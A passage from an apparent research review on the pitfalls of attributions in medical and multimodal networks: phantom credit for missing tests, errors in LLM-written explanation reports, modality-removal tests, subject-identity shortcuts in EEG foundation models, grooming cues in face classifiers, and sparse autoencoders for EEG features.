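| Leave it out of the input | 13.1% | 19.0% |

The zero in the first row is an artefact, because the filled-in value equals the baseline and so gets zero credit whatever the network does. With random participants as the baseline, the phantom share ranged from 12 to 23 percent. It was 5 to 10 percent with one test missing and 28 to 45 percent with all four missing. The predictions were much less affected, with an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.90 compared with about 0.91 on complete records, so the problem can't be detected from accuracy.

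Among the missing tests, the PET scan received the most credit despite being absent. It also had the largest effect when Kamalov put it back, changing the predicted probability by at least 10 percentage points in 26 to 43 percent of cases, compared with 3 to 10 percent for the genetic test.

Surprisingly, phantom credit appears even when the network receives nothing in place of the test. The more likely explanation is that the network learned to infer what it could about the missing scan from the memory scores and other data. Its output then differs from what a random participant's scan would give, and the Shapley value assigns that difference to PET. Kamalov suggests instead that the network responds to the absence itself, which can be informative if some kinds of patient are less likely to have the test. This fits the experiment poorly, because the networks learned only from people with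 complete records and the training program hid their tests at random, so a test's absence revealed nothing about the person.

A good reply to Kamalov's view that a faithful attribution gives a missing test no credit is that the network uses a filled-in value like any other input. In the example, changing $a$ from 1 to 0 lowers the output by 1, so a credit of 1 is faithful to the network. But, as with suppressor variables, a score that is true of the network can still mislead about the person. A doctor who reads that amyloid raised the risk will take it as a finding about the patient's brain. Labelling the score "estimated amyloid, no scan" would prevent that mistake.

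Filling gaps can also make the scores less accurate. *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (2026) found that filling gaps systematically biases the scores, with squared errors up to 3.1 times those of methods that don't fill them.

### Reports that language models write from attributions

Some systems pass the attribution scores to a language model to turn them into a paragraph for a doctor or customer. These reports are easier to read than a table of numbers, but they can be wrong. *NEURON* (2026) rated its clinical narratives 0.807 on criteria meant to reflect human needs, compared with 0.558 for the attribution scores alone. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), the most common error was the "plausible falsehood", a reasonable-sounding statement that contradicts the scores. For example, GPT-4o mini ranked the state of a loan applicant's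 checking account as the most important factor regardless of its score, apparently because one would expect a lender to do so.

Kamalov had four language models write 51,200 reports about 40 of the participants. Three were versions of Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights, and the fourth was Claude Sonnet 5.5. One prompt gave the scores and a list of the available tests without mentioning that any were missing. Another also named the missing tests. A third required a template with fields for the missing tests and the likely effect of obtaining each one. The last added a program that checked the claims and returned the false ones for correction, up to three times. Each cell gives the result for the Qwen models and then for Sonnet:

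| Prompt | Missing tests acknowledged | Claims citing a missing test as evidence | Correct about the effect of obtaining a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 48%, 90% | 2.1%, 1.0% | 39%, 17% |
| Missing tests named | 88%, 88% | 0.1%, 0.0% | 27%, 6% |
| Template | 85%, 95% | 0.2%, 0.1% | 41%, 82% |
| Template and checking | 84%, 95% | 0.2%, 0.0% | 69%, 99.9% |

Naming the missing tests therefore largely stopped the Qwen models from citing them. The 2.1 percent in the first row understates the problem, because a report contains many claims. A language model acting as judge found a missing test cited as evidence in 17.5 percent of the Qwen reports written from scores only.

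Phantom attribution contributes to this error, but less than the main result suggests. Kamalov reports that the odds of a claim citing a missing test doubled with each unit of phantom attribution, but one unit is a rise from 0 to 100 percent of the credit. By the same formula, a rise from 12 to 45 percent increases the odds by about a quarter, while each additional missing test multiplied them by 2.37.

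The last column covers statements about whether another test is worth ordering, which may be the most useful part of a report. Kamalov counted a statement as correct if it matched what happened when the real result was put back in, and counted a shift of at least 10 percentage points as a change in the assessment. The Qwen models predicted a change in 71 percent of their statements, but the assessment changed in only 26 percent of cases. Sonnet also predicted a change more often (24 percent) than one happened (17 percent), although Kamalov describes its bias as the opposite because it usually predicted no change.

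Always predicting no change would have been right for about 74 percent of the tests the Qwen models discussed and 83 percent of those Sonnet discussed. That is more accurate than the Qwen models were, even with checking, and about as accurate as Sonnet was with the template. The very low scores for Sonnet's free-form reports may partly reflect caution, because the published totals agree only if 386 statements that predicted neither outcome are counted as wrong.

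When models describe their own use of evidence, they more clearly tend to underrate what is missing. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, gave ten models either the plot summary or the poster of a film and asked for its genres, and also which genres they would choose if they had both. In the typical case, the models predicted a different answer for 9.6 percent of films, but when given both, they changed their answers for 70.1 percent. Across four tasks, the answers changed more often than predicted in 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and missing input, and in the other two they never changed. When the researchers removed a remark from the question that repeating the same answer is normal, two of the models predicted a change for 32 percent of films instead of 10 percent.

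A language model cannot predict from a table of scores how the network would respond to a missing result. Kamalov's checking program could determine this because it had the hidden results. Sonnet's 99.9 percent therefore shows that it can correct a statement when given the answer, which a clinic would not have. A clinic could instead run the network with several plausible results, such as high and low amyloid, and report whether the prediction changes.

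Checking did not improve statements about whether an available test raised or lowered the risk. Under every prompt, the Qwen models got 86 to 88 percent of these statements right, and Sonnet got nearly all of them right. In the sampled Qwen reports, the checking program recognised only 120 claims about direction or ranking, while the language-model judge found 8,615 about direction alone. Model size made more difference. With the template, accuracy rose from 74 percent for the smallest Qwen model to 92 percent for the largest. These figures depend on the judge, and there is little evidence that it is accurate. A physician confirmed the reference answers for 24 reports, but one of the two models used as judges had drafted those answers.

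Conversely, when no test was missing, 3.0 percent of the Qwen reports described one as unavailable. This never happened with the template, which has a field that the model can fill with "none".

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a more thorough check. One language model extracts the rank, direction and value of each feature from the report, the system compares them with the original scores, and another model writes the corrections. This check could catch many errors of direction, but a report will still pass if it accurately repeats scores that give a third of the credit to a scan nobody performed.

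### When video, sound and text all show the same thing

Removal tests on speech and video have a different problem. If a network loses more accuracy without the words than without the voice, the words may contain more information. Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026), in *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, tried to make the modalities equally informative. They chose 27 subjects, such as a barking dog or someone playing a guitar, and found a video, a sound and a written passage for each. People recognised the subject from any one of the three alone 93 to 95 percent of the time.

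The models had to recognise the subject and then answer a question about it, such as how many strings a guitar has. The researchers replaced every combination of modalities with material about other subjects. Each question had five options, including declining to answer.

Across ten models, average accuracy was 90.0 percent with the original inputs. It fell to 70.5 percent when the text was replaced with text about something else, 83.9 percent when the video was replaced in the same way, and 89.3 percent when the audio was. Text also had the highest Shapley value in all ten models. Audio had a negative value in seven, and Al Nazi and colleagues conclude that audio is "actively detrimental" in most models.

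The conclusion about audio does not follow, as the calculation for Gemini 2.0 shows. Its audio value of −0.24 is a weighted average of what the right sound adds to accuracy in four situations:

| Other modalities that show the right subject | Accuracy with the wrong sound | Accuracy with the right sound | Weight | Contribution, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8% | 10.2% | 1/3 | −23.9 |
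| Video | 65.5% | 62.0% | 1/6 | −0.6 |
| Text | 80.0% | 82.4% | 1/6 | +0.4 |
| Video and text | 90.2% | 89.8% | 1/3 | −0.1 |

Nearly all of the negative value comes from the first row, where the correct answer changes. When all three modalities are wrong, declining to answer is nearly always correct. When only the sound is right, the correct answer is usually the one that fits the sound. A model that declines whenever the modalities disagree therefore loses accuracy when the right sound replaces the wrong one, even though the sound has not misled it. The other three rows suggest that Gemini 2.0 hardly uses the sound. Text's lead is unaffected, because the case where all three are wrong enters all three Shapley values in the same way.

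Al Nazi and colleagues acknowledge that the written passages may contain clues beyond the subject, which could explain part of text's lead. They also had two Qwen models answer without any options. Replacing the text again lowered accuracy the most, by about 20 points. But when only one modality was right, accuracy was lowest if that modality was text, at 0.8 to 4.3 percent. These models seem to need the text in combination with other modalities.

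### Removing modalities in emotion recognition

In data from people, the words usually contribute most to recognising emotions. Wang and Beigi (2025), in *Quality-Controlled Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversations with Identity-Based Transfer Learning*, trained networks on different combinations of inputs from two collections. MELD contains television dialogue labelled with seven emotions, and IEMOCAP contains conversations between actors, here labelled with four:

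| Input | Accuracy on MELD | Accuracy on IEMOCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 58.1% | 66.2% |
| Video | 42.3% | 52.1% |
| Text and sound | 62.5% | 72.9% |
| Text and video | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| Sound and video | 48.7% | 58.3% |
| All three | 64.8% | 74.3% |

On MELD, adding sound and video to text raised the score by 6.7 points, while adding text to sound and video raised it by 16.1 points. *Expert-Guided Multimodal Fusion for Unified Emotion and Sentiment Analysis* (2026) likewise reports that removing text harmed its system most, with a drop of 20.44 percent on MELD. In *Beyond Generative Decoding* (2026), adding video to text increased the error in judging how positive a speaker's opinion was from 0.552 to 0.631, though it slightly improved the simpler judgement of whether the opinion was positive or negative.

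The pattern is not universal. *Pioneering Multimodal Emotion Recognition in the Era of Large Models* (2025) let models describe emotions freely instead of choosing from a list, and found video (55.6 percent) slightly ahead of text (54.8 percent) and sound (47.2 percent). Text also can't fully replace the other modalities. *TRIAD* (2026) gave Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus ambiguous questions and replaced the sound or image with a human-written description that included notes on tone of voice. Accuracy fell by 3.8 to 9.9 points, depending on what the descriptions replaced.

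A modality that adds little accuracy can still affect many predictions. In *When Audio and Video Mislead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested three existing models without further training. They kept the transcript and earlier dialogue fixed while they removed the sound and video or replaced them with those from another conversation. On MELD, Qwen2.5-Omni was correct 61.9 percent of the time with text alone and 62.8 percent with text, sound and video, a difference that could be chance. Yet replacing the sound changed 15 percent of its predictions, and replacing both sound and video changed 19 percent and lowered accuracy to 58.2 percent. The model was clearly using the sound, but the replacement speech also contained different words, so the experiment does not show that the model was using tone of voice. It also does not show how much emotion the speakers' voices carried, just as swapping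 rewards did not show how Xie's simulated participants chose.

When Kim and colleagues replace a modality, they compare the result with the results from the complete input and from leaving that modality out. The second comparison is necessary because a drop from the complete input may only reflect the loss of useful evidence. On MELD, Qwen's accuracy with the wrong sound and video was 3.7 points below its accuracy from text alone, so the wrong recordings did mislead it. On IEMOCAP, MiniCPM-o also did worse with the wrong recordings than with the right ones, but it did 1.6 points better than with text alone, an odd advantage that depends on how one counts failed outputs.

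### Why credit, lost accuracy and retraining can disagree

Suppose a participant's voice $v$ and words $w$ are each +1 if the participant is depressed and −1 if not, without exception. A network computes $0.3v + 0.7w$ and predicts depression when the result is above zero. Different tests of the network then give these results:

| Test | Words | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Share of credit within each prediction | 70% | 30% |
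| Accuracy lost when zero replaces the input | 0 points | 0 points |
| Accuracy lost when the input comes from a random participant | 50 points | 0 points |
| Accuracy lost after retraining without the input | 0 points | 0 points |

With the words set to zero, the output is $0.3v$, which still has the correct sign. When another participant's words are swapped in, the output follows those words and is wrong half of the time, if half the participants are depressed. A network retrained without words would learn to use the voice and be right every time. These results are all valid because they measure different things. The credit describes how an output arose. Setting the words to zero shows how well the network would work if the transcript were missing, swapping them shows how easily a wrong transcript would cause errors, and retraining shows whether transcripts are worth collecting.

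A network for judging sentiment shows a similar disagreement. Kong, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness*, calculated Shapley values for 728 clips of people speaking to a camera. Sound or video received the most credit for the predicted strength of sentiment in 165 clips, or 23 percent. Yet when the researchers retrained the main part of the system on text alone, its average error only rose from 0.597 to 0.601, which is within the variation between training runs. When they removed inputs without retraining, the error rose to 0.801 without text, but only to 0.611 without sound and 0.604 without video. Sound and video evidently influence many individual predictions without making them much more accurate overall.

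As Parcalabescu and Frank warned, accuracy can fail to show that a model relies on an input if its answers are wrong both with and without that input. *OmniAssistBench* (2026) removed the sound from videos in which people ask an assistant for help. The models' answers mostly changed from one wrong answer to another, and their scores barely moved.

All these comparisons assume that the removed information is gone. Kong and colleagues removed words after a language model had encoded the whole sentence, so the vectors for the remaining words could still contain traces of the missing ones. When they deleted the words before encoding instead, the system's F1 on the same clips fell from 0.639 to 0.607. The choice mattered even more for individual words, where the two methods' effects on the probability of the predicted class had a correlation of only 0.29.

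Deleting an input completely produces unusual recordings, so *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. The scores must predict what happens when inputs are removed, and the network's training must have included that kind of removal. Kamalov's networks that were trained with hidden tests meet the second condition, but a depression network trained only on complete interviews does not.

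## Audits that find networks recognising the person

Removal tests can separate a participant's words from their voice, but both carry information about who is speaking. Brain recordings, movements and photographs also differ from person to person. If each participant has only one label, a network can learn to recognise participants and output their labels. It can then label every recording of a depressed participant correctly without having learned anything about depression.

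### How splitting recordings rewards recognition

Whether recognising people raises a network's test accuracy depends on how researchers divide their data. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* gives an example with four people and a program that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, two patients walk at 0.6 and 0.2, and each person has ten records. If the same people are in the training and test data, the program can be right every time, because a speed of 0.4 always belongs to the same healthy person. If the test people are new, the program misclassifies the slow healthy walker and the fast patient, and its accuracy is about 50 percent.

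Many EEG studies have divided their data in a way that allows networks to recognise the person. Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024) describe in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* how researchers often cut each recording into segments and assign the segments at random, which puts the same people in the training and test sets. *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning* adds that no advance in network design can correct for such a split.

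Subject-disjoint testing, which puts no person in both the training and test sets, stops a network from recalling labels. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* argues, however, that the usual theory of cross-validation assumes a split that is independent of the data, and that dividing by identity breaks this assumption. The objection is strongest when there are few participants, since the people in the test set may then differ greatly from those in the training set. But a diagnostic network has to work on new patients, so testing it on new people is still the relevant test. Testing on familiar people makes sense mainly for a device that each user calibrates, such as a cursor controlled by brain signals.

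### Shuffled diagnoses

Wang, Li and colleagues, in *What Causes Performance Degradation in Cross-Subject EEG Classification?*, trained the same type of network on tasks where a person's label changes from moment to moment and on tasks where it never changes. They tested each network with a random split of the segments and with a split by person. These are the F1 scores, in percent:

| Task | Label within a person | Random split | Split by person |
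|---|---|---|---|
| Which of three kinds of stimulus appeared | Varies | 67.63 | 65.77 |
| Imagined movement of fists or feet | Varies | 65.98 | 65.38 |
| Alzheimer's, frontotemporal dementia or neither | Fixed | 97.66 | 47.89 |
| Parkinson's or not | Fixed | 98.55 | 60.15 |
| Second Parkinson's dataset: standard or unusual stimulus | Varies | 65.25 | 64.35 |
| Second Parkinson's dataset: Parkinson's or not | Fixed | 98.35 | 67.69 |

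The last two rows come from the same 50 people, so ordinary differences between brains should affect both tasks. Only diagnosis gets much worse when the network is tested on people it wasn't trained on. This could also be because signs of Parkinson's vary more between people than responses to a stimulus do.

Two further experiments on the same 50 people are more direct. In the subject-discrimination experiment, Wang, Li and colleagues trained the network to identify the person instead of the disease. It scored 98.59 percent, slightly better than it had at detecting Parkinson's, even though there were now 50 possible answers instead of two. The recordings therefore contain enough information to recognise people.

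The label-permutation experiment shuffled the diagnoses among the participants but gave all of a person's segments the same new label, so a patient could be labelled healthy in every segment. Signs of disease cannot help predict these labels, yet the network still scored 98.15 percent with a random split. When the test set contained only new people, it scored 49.60 percent, which is chance. Shuffling the stimulus labels instead reduced the network to chance under both splits, because recognising a person does not help when that person has both labels.

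The near-perfect score of 98.35 percent is therefore no evidence that the network detects Parkinson's. The network trained on real diagnoses may still have combined recognition with real signs of the disease, so the experiment doesn't prove that it used only identity. The score of 67.69 percent on new people is an imprecise estimate of its ability, because each test set had only about ten people and the result varied between splits with a standard deviation of 9.23 points.

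The same checks work on other recordings. *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* uses label permutation to measure how much recognising the person inflates the results of digital Parkinson's studies. In *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, a classifier identified the children from movement data without error. A classifier trained on shuffled diagnoses also scored above chance when recordings of the same children were in both the training and test sets.

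### The Identity Trap in EEG foundation models

Recent EEG research often starts from a foundation model, a network already trained to fill in hidden parts of thousands of hours of unlabelled recordings. Researchers then fine-tune it on a small labelled dataset. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Theory to Application*, fine-tuned one such model, LaBraM, to detect stress in 18 graduate students. The students filled in a questionnaire and then sat with their eyes open for five minutes while the researchers recorded their EEG. The best balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for the two classes, was 0.90.

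Wang, Zhang and colleagues assigned whole recordings to the training and test sets, but the same student could have recordings in both. They also tried four random splits. The network scored 0.87 to 0.90 on three of them and 0.67 on the other, partly because each test had only two recordings with elevated stress. The network averaged 0.81 with the earlier training on unlabelled EEG and 0.54 without it. They took this as evidence that the earlier training supplies useful knowledge of EEG, but it may also have supplied features that distinguish one student from another.

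*The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (Lin, Wu and Jung, 2026) reports a subject-disjoint test on this dataset. Jung also co-wrote the earlier study. LaBraM and two other foundation models, CBraMod and REVE, now scored between 0.43 and 0.50, no better than guessing. Recognition of the students is the obvious explanation for the difference, but it may not be the only one. The earlier study tuned its settings to this dataset, scored five-second windows and reported its best split, while Lin and colleagues used standard settings, scored whole recordings and averaged over several runs.

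They then examined what the three models store about people, using four datasets. In one, each person provided recordings at rest and during mental arithmetic, and in another, after normal sleep and after a night without sleep. In the other two, the label is mostly or entirely fixed for each person: Alzheimer's disease or no dementia in one, and high or normal stress in the other. Earlier research had established EEG signs of mental arithmetic and Alzheimer's that hold across people, but none for stress or lack of sleep.

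For each five-second window, a model produces a vector $z_i$ of 200 or 512 numbers. Variance decomposition measures how much of the spread among these vectors comes from differences between people:

$$\text{identity share} = \frac{\sum_p n_p \lVert \bar z_p - \bar z \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert z_i - \bar z \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar z$ is the average of all windows, and $\bar z_p$ is the average of the $n_p$ windows from person $p$. The label share replaces each person's average with each label's average. Suppose a single feature is 1 at rest and 3 during arithmetic for one person, and 7 and 9 for another. The overall average is 5, and the squared distances from it add up to 40. The two people's averages, 2 and 8, account for 36 of that 40, so the identity share is 90 percent. The averages for rest and arithmetic, 4 and 6, account for the other 4, so the label share is 10 percent.

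The ranges below cover the three models:

| Dataset | Identity share before fine-tuning | Identity share after | Label share before | Label share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental arithmetic | 27–30% | 45–60% | 1.1–1.8% | 2.6–9.7% |
| Lack of sleep | 31–39% | 49–51% | 0.5–2.2% | 0.3% |
| Alzheimer's | 46–59% | 79–82% | 4.6–6.6% | 5.2–13.3% |
| Stress | 18–21% | 53–81% | 1.4–2.9% | 2.2–2.6% |

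Even random vectors would give some identity share, because their averages differ slightly between people. With $S$ people and $N$ windows, that share would be about $(S-1)/(N-1)$, or 2 percent for the arithmetic data. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the share before fine-tuning was 13 to 89 times the corresponding random baseline.

These multiples are less informative than the shares. The baseline shrinks as the number of windows grows, so a share of 21 percent in the stress data is 71 times the baseline, while a share of 30 percent in the arithmetic data is less than 15 times. The baseline also treats windows as independent, although neighbouring windows from one recording resemble each other for many reasons. Each person in the Alzheimer's data has only one recording, so anything peculiar to that session, such as electrode placement, counts as identity. Still, in every case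 identity accounted for far more of the spread than the label did.

Fine-tuning increased the identity share in all 12 combinations, by 10 to 63 points, although it should make the label more prominent. Part of this is unavoidable for Alzheimer's and stress, where the labels divide people into two groups, so separating the labels also separates people. That does not explain the rise for arithmetic and sleep, where everyone has both labels. The label share rose by 0.6 to 8.4 points where an EEG sign was already known, and changed by between −1.9 and +0.8 points elsewhere. These ranges overlap slightly, although Lin and colleagues describe them as separate. Fine-tuning also did little to improve prediction. In nine of the 12 combinations, the fine-tuned networks were less accurate on new people than a simple classifier trained on the original features.

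### Erasing identity from the features

A large identity share does not show that identity affects predictions. To test whether it does, Lin and colleagues used LEACE, which changes the features as little as possible while preventing any linear classifier from recovering a chosen fact, here who the person is. For 36 people, LEACE removes 35 dimensions from the features.

Suppose the network in the arithmetic example has a second feature, equal to 2 for the first person and 8 for the second in both conditions. Both features are higher for the second person, and erasing identity leaves only their difference. This difference is −1 at rest and +1 during arithmetic for both people, so it separates the conditions perfectly. A classifier could find it without erasure, but may miss it when trained on few people because the differences between people are much larger.

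On the arithmetic data, erasure raised accuracy by 12.0 points for LaBraM, 6.0 for CBraMod and 7.4 for REVE. LaBraM reached 0.875, passing a simple classifier that used hand-picked EEG measurements and scored 0.847, which had been better than all three models before erasure. On the sleep data, where accuracy was close to chance, the gains were 0.9 to 7.4 points, so the 6 to 12 points that Lin and colleagues highlight come from the arithmetic data alone. Accuracy rose by 4 to 27 points on three further datasets with established EEG signs. On two datasets without such signs, the effect ranged from a loss of 18 points to a gain of 5.

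These gains are good evidence that information about the person can interfere with a prediction, but not that the network used identity as a shortcut. Each person has every label at some point, so identity alone can't predict the label. Identity could serve as a shortcut for Alzheimer's, but the test can't be used there because the diagnosis never changes within a person. Any difference between the average patient and the average healthy participant is therefore also a difference between people, so erasing identity erases the diagnosis too.

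Lin and colleagues appear to have applied the erasure to all participants before testing the label classifier, so the gains may not carry over to a new person whose typical recording is unknown. LEACE also only prevents linear classifiers from identifying the person. After the erasure, a small neural network could still identify the person in 56 percent of windows from REVE in the sleep data, compared with about 3 percent for guessing among 36 people.

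Lin and colleagues also looked for the part of the signal that reveals who the person is. The power of an EEG recording falls smoothly as frequency $f$ increases, with a few peaks where the brain produces a rhythm:

$$\log_{10} P(f) = b - \chi \log_{10} f + \text{peaks}$$

The smooth part of the signal's spectrum is called the 1/f background. Its height $b$ and slope $\chi$ are fairly stable within a person and differ between people. The background was removed by estimating it for each electrode, dividing the signal's strength at every frequency by that estimate, and turning the result back into a recording.

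Removing the background lowered the accuracy of a classifier trained to identify people from LaBraM's or CBraMod's features by 9 to 19 percentage points, while removing the peaks changed it by less than one point. The processing itself is therefore unlikely to have caused the loss, although a recording without its background may differ more from the networks' training data than one without peaks. The background is also only one source of identity. With CBraMod's features on the arithmetic data, the classifier still identified people 74 percent of the time without the background, down from 93 percent. With REVE's features, it identified people at least 93 percent of the time on every dataset, and removing the background made almost no difference, so those features must contain other information that identifies people.

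### Traits that carry over to new people

Under subject-disjoint testing, a network can't score well by remembering particular people, but it can still do so by detecting traits that are more common among patients. Suppose the patients in a dementia study are older on average than the healthy participants. A network that estimates age from EEG would then do well on new people from the same study, though it would often mistake a healthy 85-year-old for a patient. The three foundation models scored 0.75 to 0.81 on new people in the Alzheimer's data. They could have reached that accuracy by detecting the disease, a trait that happens to go with it in this group, or some of both.

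For a condition that comes and goes, such as stress, Lin and colleagues recommend recording each person with and without it, so that stable traits can't predict the label. For a fixed diagnosis such as dementia, where this isn't possible, they argue that researchers need independent physiological evidence that the features reflect the disease. Matching the groups on age, sex and education, as in the ANDROIDS interviews, rules out those traits as explanations, but not traits that nobody measured. Testing on a group recruited elsewhere can reveal that a model relied on a trait peculiar to the original study. Researchers can also look for specific traits inside a model, for example with sparse autoencoders, which break its activity down into simpler features.

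### Interviewers' questions

In the depression interviews, a shortcut can work on new people without the network recognising anyone, because Ellie's follow-up questions can reveal their labels.

Burdisso and colleagues already knew that Ellie chooses from 191 fixed prompts and adapts her questions to the answers, and they noticed that published systems given both sides of the conversation tended to score higher. They then trained separate networks on each side and confirmed that the questions were enough to predict the label.

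The researchers then located the shortcut by marking every word to which their graph-based network gave a probability of depression above one half. The network produces these probabilities itself, so they needed no separate attribution method. The marked words were scattered throughout the answers but clustered in a few of the questions, and in one interview only four questions contained any. The question "have you been diagnosed with depression" was not one of the four, probably because Ellie can ask it whatever the answer is. The researchers had to read the transcript to see that the questions following a "yes" revealed the label.

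They also used the shortcut deliberately. Classifying a participant as depressed only when both the question network and the answer network did so raised the F1 score to 0.90, the best result from text on this dataset at the time. But neither this experiment nor the separate networks show how a single network given the whole conversation would use the shortcut. Published systems that take Ellie's questions as input may rely on it, but testing them would require changing those questions.

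Watawana and colleagues used the same kind of map on other interviews. In E-DAIC, the marked words again clustered around questions about therapy and coping. In the Italian interviews, they clustered around questions about family, work and the past week. The timing of these questions varied, so the network had apparently learned the type of question and not just its position. It is less clear why these questions separate the groups than why Ellie's follow-ups do.

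The transcripts may be part of the explanation. Neither collection provides a transcript of the interviewer, so Watawana and colleagues treated the stretches between a participant's utterances as the interviewer's and ran speech recognition on them. These stretches can include silence. In one E-DAIC excerpt, the interviewer's lines include "Thanks for watching!", which Ellie is unlikely to have said and which speech recognition programs sometimes produce when nobody is speaking. A network given only the interviewer's words might therefore detect some of the participant's pauses.

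### Grooming and camera angle

Photographs of faces contain cues that people choose, such as make-up and glasses. CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, is widely used to train face classifiers. According to *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026), the CelebA labels for "wearing lipstick" and "male" have a correlation of −0.789, so a network could learn to classify gender largely by detecting lipstick.

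Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2024), in *FaceX*, examined a gender classifier with this bias. GradCAM maps for six randomly chosen faces highlighted the mouth in some and not in others, so anyone who checked only a few photographs could have missed the problem. FaceX therefore combines the maps for a whole test set. It divides each face into regions such as hair, eyes and lips, averages the scores of the pixels in each region, and then averages each region over all the photographs that show it. It also displays the small image patches with the highest scores. For this classifier, the combined map highlighted the mouth, and the patches showed lipstick.

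Researchers did find this shortcut with an attribution map, but only after pooling, and they already knew what to look for because they had selected training photographs in which the cue and the label went together. The patches matter because the map of regions would look much the same if the network were using the shape of the lips. Xiao concluded from a heatmap centred on the eyes and mouth that a network had extracted meaningful facial features, but a classifier that relied on lipstick could produce a similar heatmap.

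A longer dispute concerns a 2017 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, who trained a classifier on photographs from a dating website. Given one photograph of a gay man and one of a straight man, the classifier correctly picked the gay man 81 percent of the time. For pairs of women, the figure was 71 percent. Wang and Kosinski attributed much of this accuracy to face shape and suggested that prenatal hormones were the cause.

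Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell, in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, proposed a simpler explanation. They noticed differences in make-up, glasses and facial hair in the study's composite portraits, and confirmed them in a survey of 8,000 Americans. Answers to seven yes-or-no questions, mostly about make-up, hair and glasses, distinguished lesbian from straight women 70 percent of the time, nearly as well as the classifier. The three researchers also argued that straight men tend to photograph themselves from below, which makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller, so the camera angle could explain an apparent difference in face shape.

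This explanation came from knowledge of how people present themselves, without any test of the classifier. The survey shows that grooming contains enough information to match the classifier's accuracy for women, but a network could reach that accuracy in other ways.

In *A Replication Study*, Leuner (2019) tested some of these cues on 20,910 photographs from dating websites. A similar classifier scored 68 percent for men and 77 percent for women. When Leuner balanced the photographs so that equal numbers of gay and straight men had facial hair, the score for men was still 67 percent. Balancing glasses gave the same result, so neither cue is necessary. The upward or downward tilt of the head correlated only weakly with orientation (0.03 for men and 0.10 for women). This counts against camera angle as the main explanation, though the test was weak because Leuner had already excluded photographs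 with a tilt of more than 10 degrees.

Tests that removed facial detail gave stronger evidence about face shape. Leuner shrank each photograph to 25 coloured squares, leaving almost no facial detail, and trained a new classifier. It scored 63 percent for men and 72 percent for women, only about five points below the classifier that used the full photographs. Dawei Wang (2022), in *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*, masked the photographs until only a thin border of background remained. Both the border and a set of three numbers, one for the brightness of each colour, predicted orientation better than chance.

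Recognising the person may also have raised Leuner's scores. Some people supplied several photographs, and Leuner describes dividing the data at random, so the same person may have been in both the training and test sets. Even without that problem, the results on blurred photographs show that colour and brightness can predict the label, so the original classifier's accuracy is not evidence of a difference in facial structure. They do not show how much that classifier relied on colour and brightness.

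## Reading a network's internal features and building networks that can be read

Some researchers look for meaningful features inside a trained network, and others build networks that are simple enough to read. Both approaches aim to show what a network computes between its input and its output, which retraining on blurred photographs and scoring the network's inputs do not show.

### Splitting a layer's activity into features

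Each layer of a network turns a recording into a list of numbers, one for each neuron. These numbers are often hard to interpret individually. For example, one neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network with more features than neurons stores several unrelated features in the same neurons.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It rewrites a layer's activity $h$ as a much longer list $z$, whose entries are called latents, and then rebuilds the activity from that list:

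$$z = \text{TopK}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights to make $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible. Since only a few latents can be active at once, each one has to stand for a pattern that often occurs as a unit.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the autoencoder has three latents, which add multiples of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) to the rebuilt activity. If a blink raises both neurons to 3, the autoencoder can describe (3, 3) with the third latent alone. Blinking then has its own latent, although neither neuron stands for blinking. The researcher still has to work out what the latent means, by looking at the recordings that activate it most or by removing something from the input and checking whether the latent changes.

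Cammarata disputes that networks need untangling, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons in early image networks looked incoherent because of ordinary design problems and weak tools. With a better design but the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. If that holds more widely, researchers could study neurons directly. But the evidence comes from image and language models, and interpretations are harder to check with EEG because people can't tell at a glance what a brain recording contains.

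### Alpha waves and the size of an edit

Cao, Li and Zhu (2026), in *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, tested the practice of naming latents by editing the input. They trained sparse autoencoders on two EEG foundation models, CBraMod and REVE, and on DINOv3, an image model that received each recording as a picture. They used three datasets and three depths in each model, for a total of 27 combinations. Each autoencoder allowed 32 active latents at a time.

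They removed the alpha band, the part of the signal between 8 and 12 Hz, and measured how often each latent was active before and after. As a control, they removed an equally wide band from 30 to 34 Hz. If $f_j$ is the share of the recording's pieces on which latent $j$ is active, their ratio is

$$R = \frac{\text{mean}_j\,|f_j^{\text{alpha removed}} - f_j^{\text{original}}|}{\text{mean}_j\,|f_j^{\text{control removed}} - f_j^{\text{original}}|}$$

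The average ratio was 7.33, but this is weaker evidence that the models have features for alpha waves than it seems. EEG is much stronger at low frequencies, so removing alpha changed the recordings in the three datasets 8.25, 6.05 and 3.39 times as much as removing the control band did.

To make the comparison fair, Cao and colleagues weakened the larger edit on each trial until both edits distorted the signal equally. They also tried dividing the original responses by two measures of the size of the edit:

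| Comparison | Average ratio | Combinations above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both bands fully removed | 7.33 | 27 of 27 |
| Edits matched for distortion | 1.42 | 19 of 27 |
| Full response divided by change in the signal | 1.32 | 17 of 27 |
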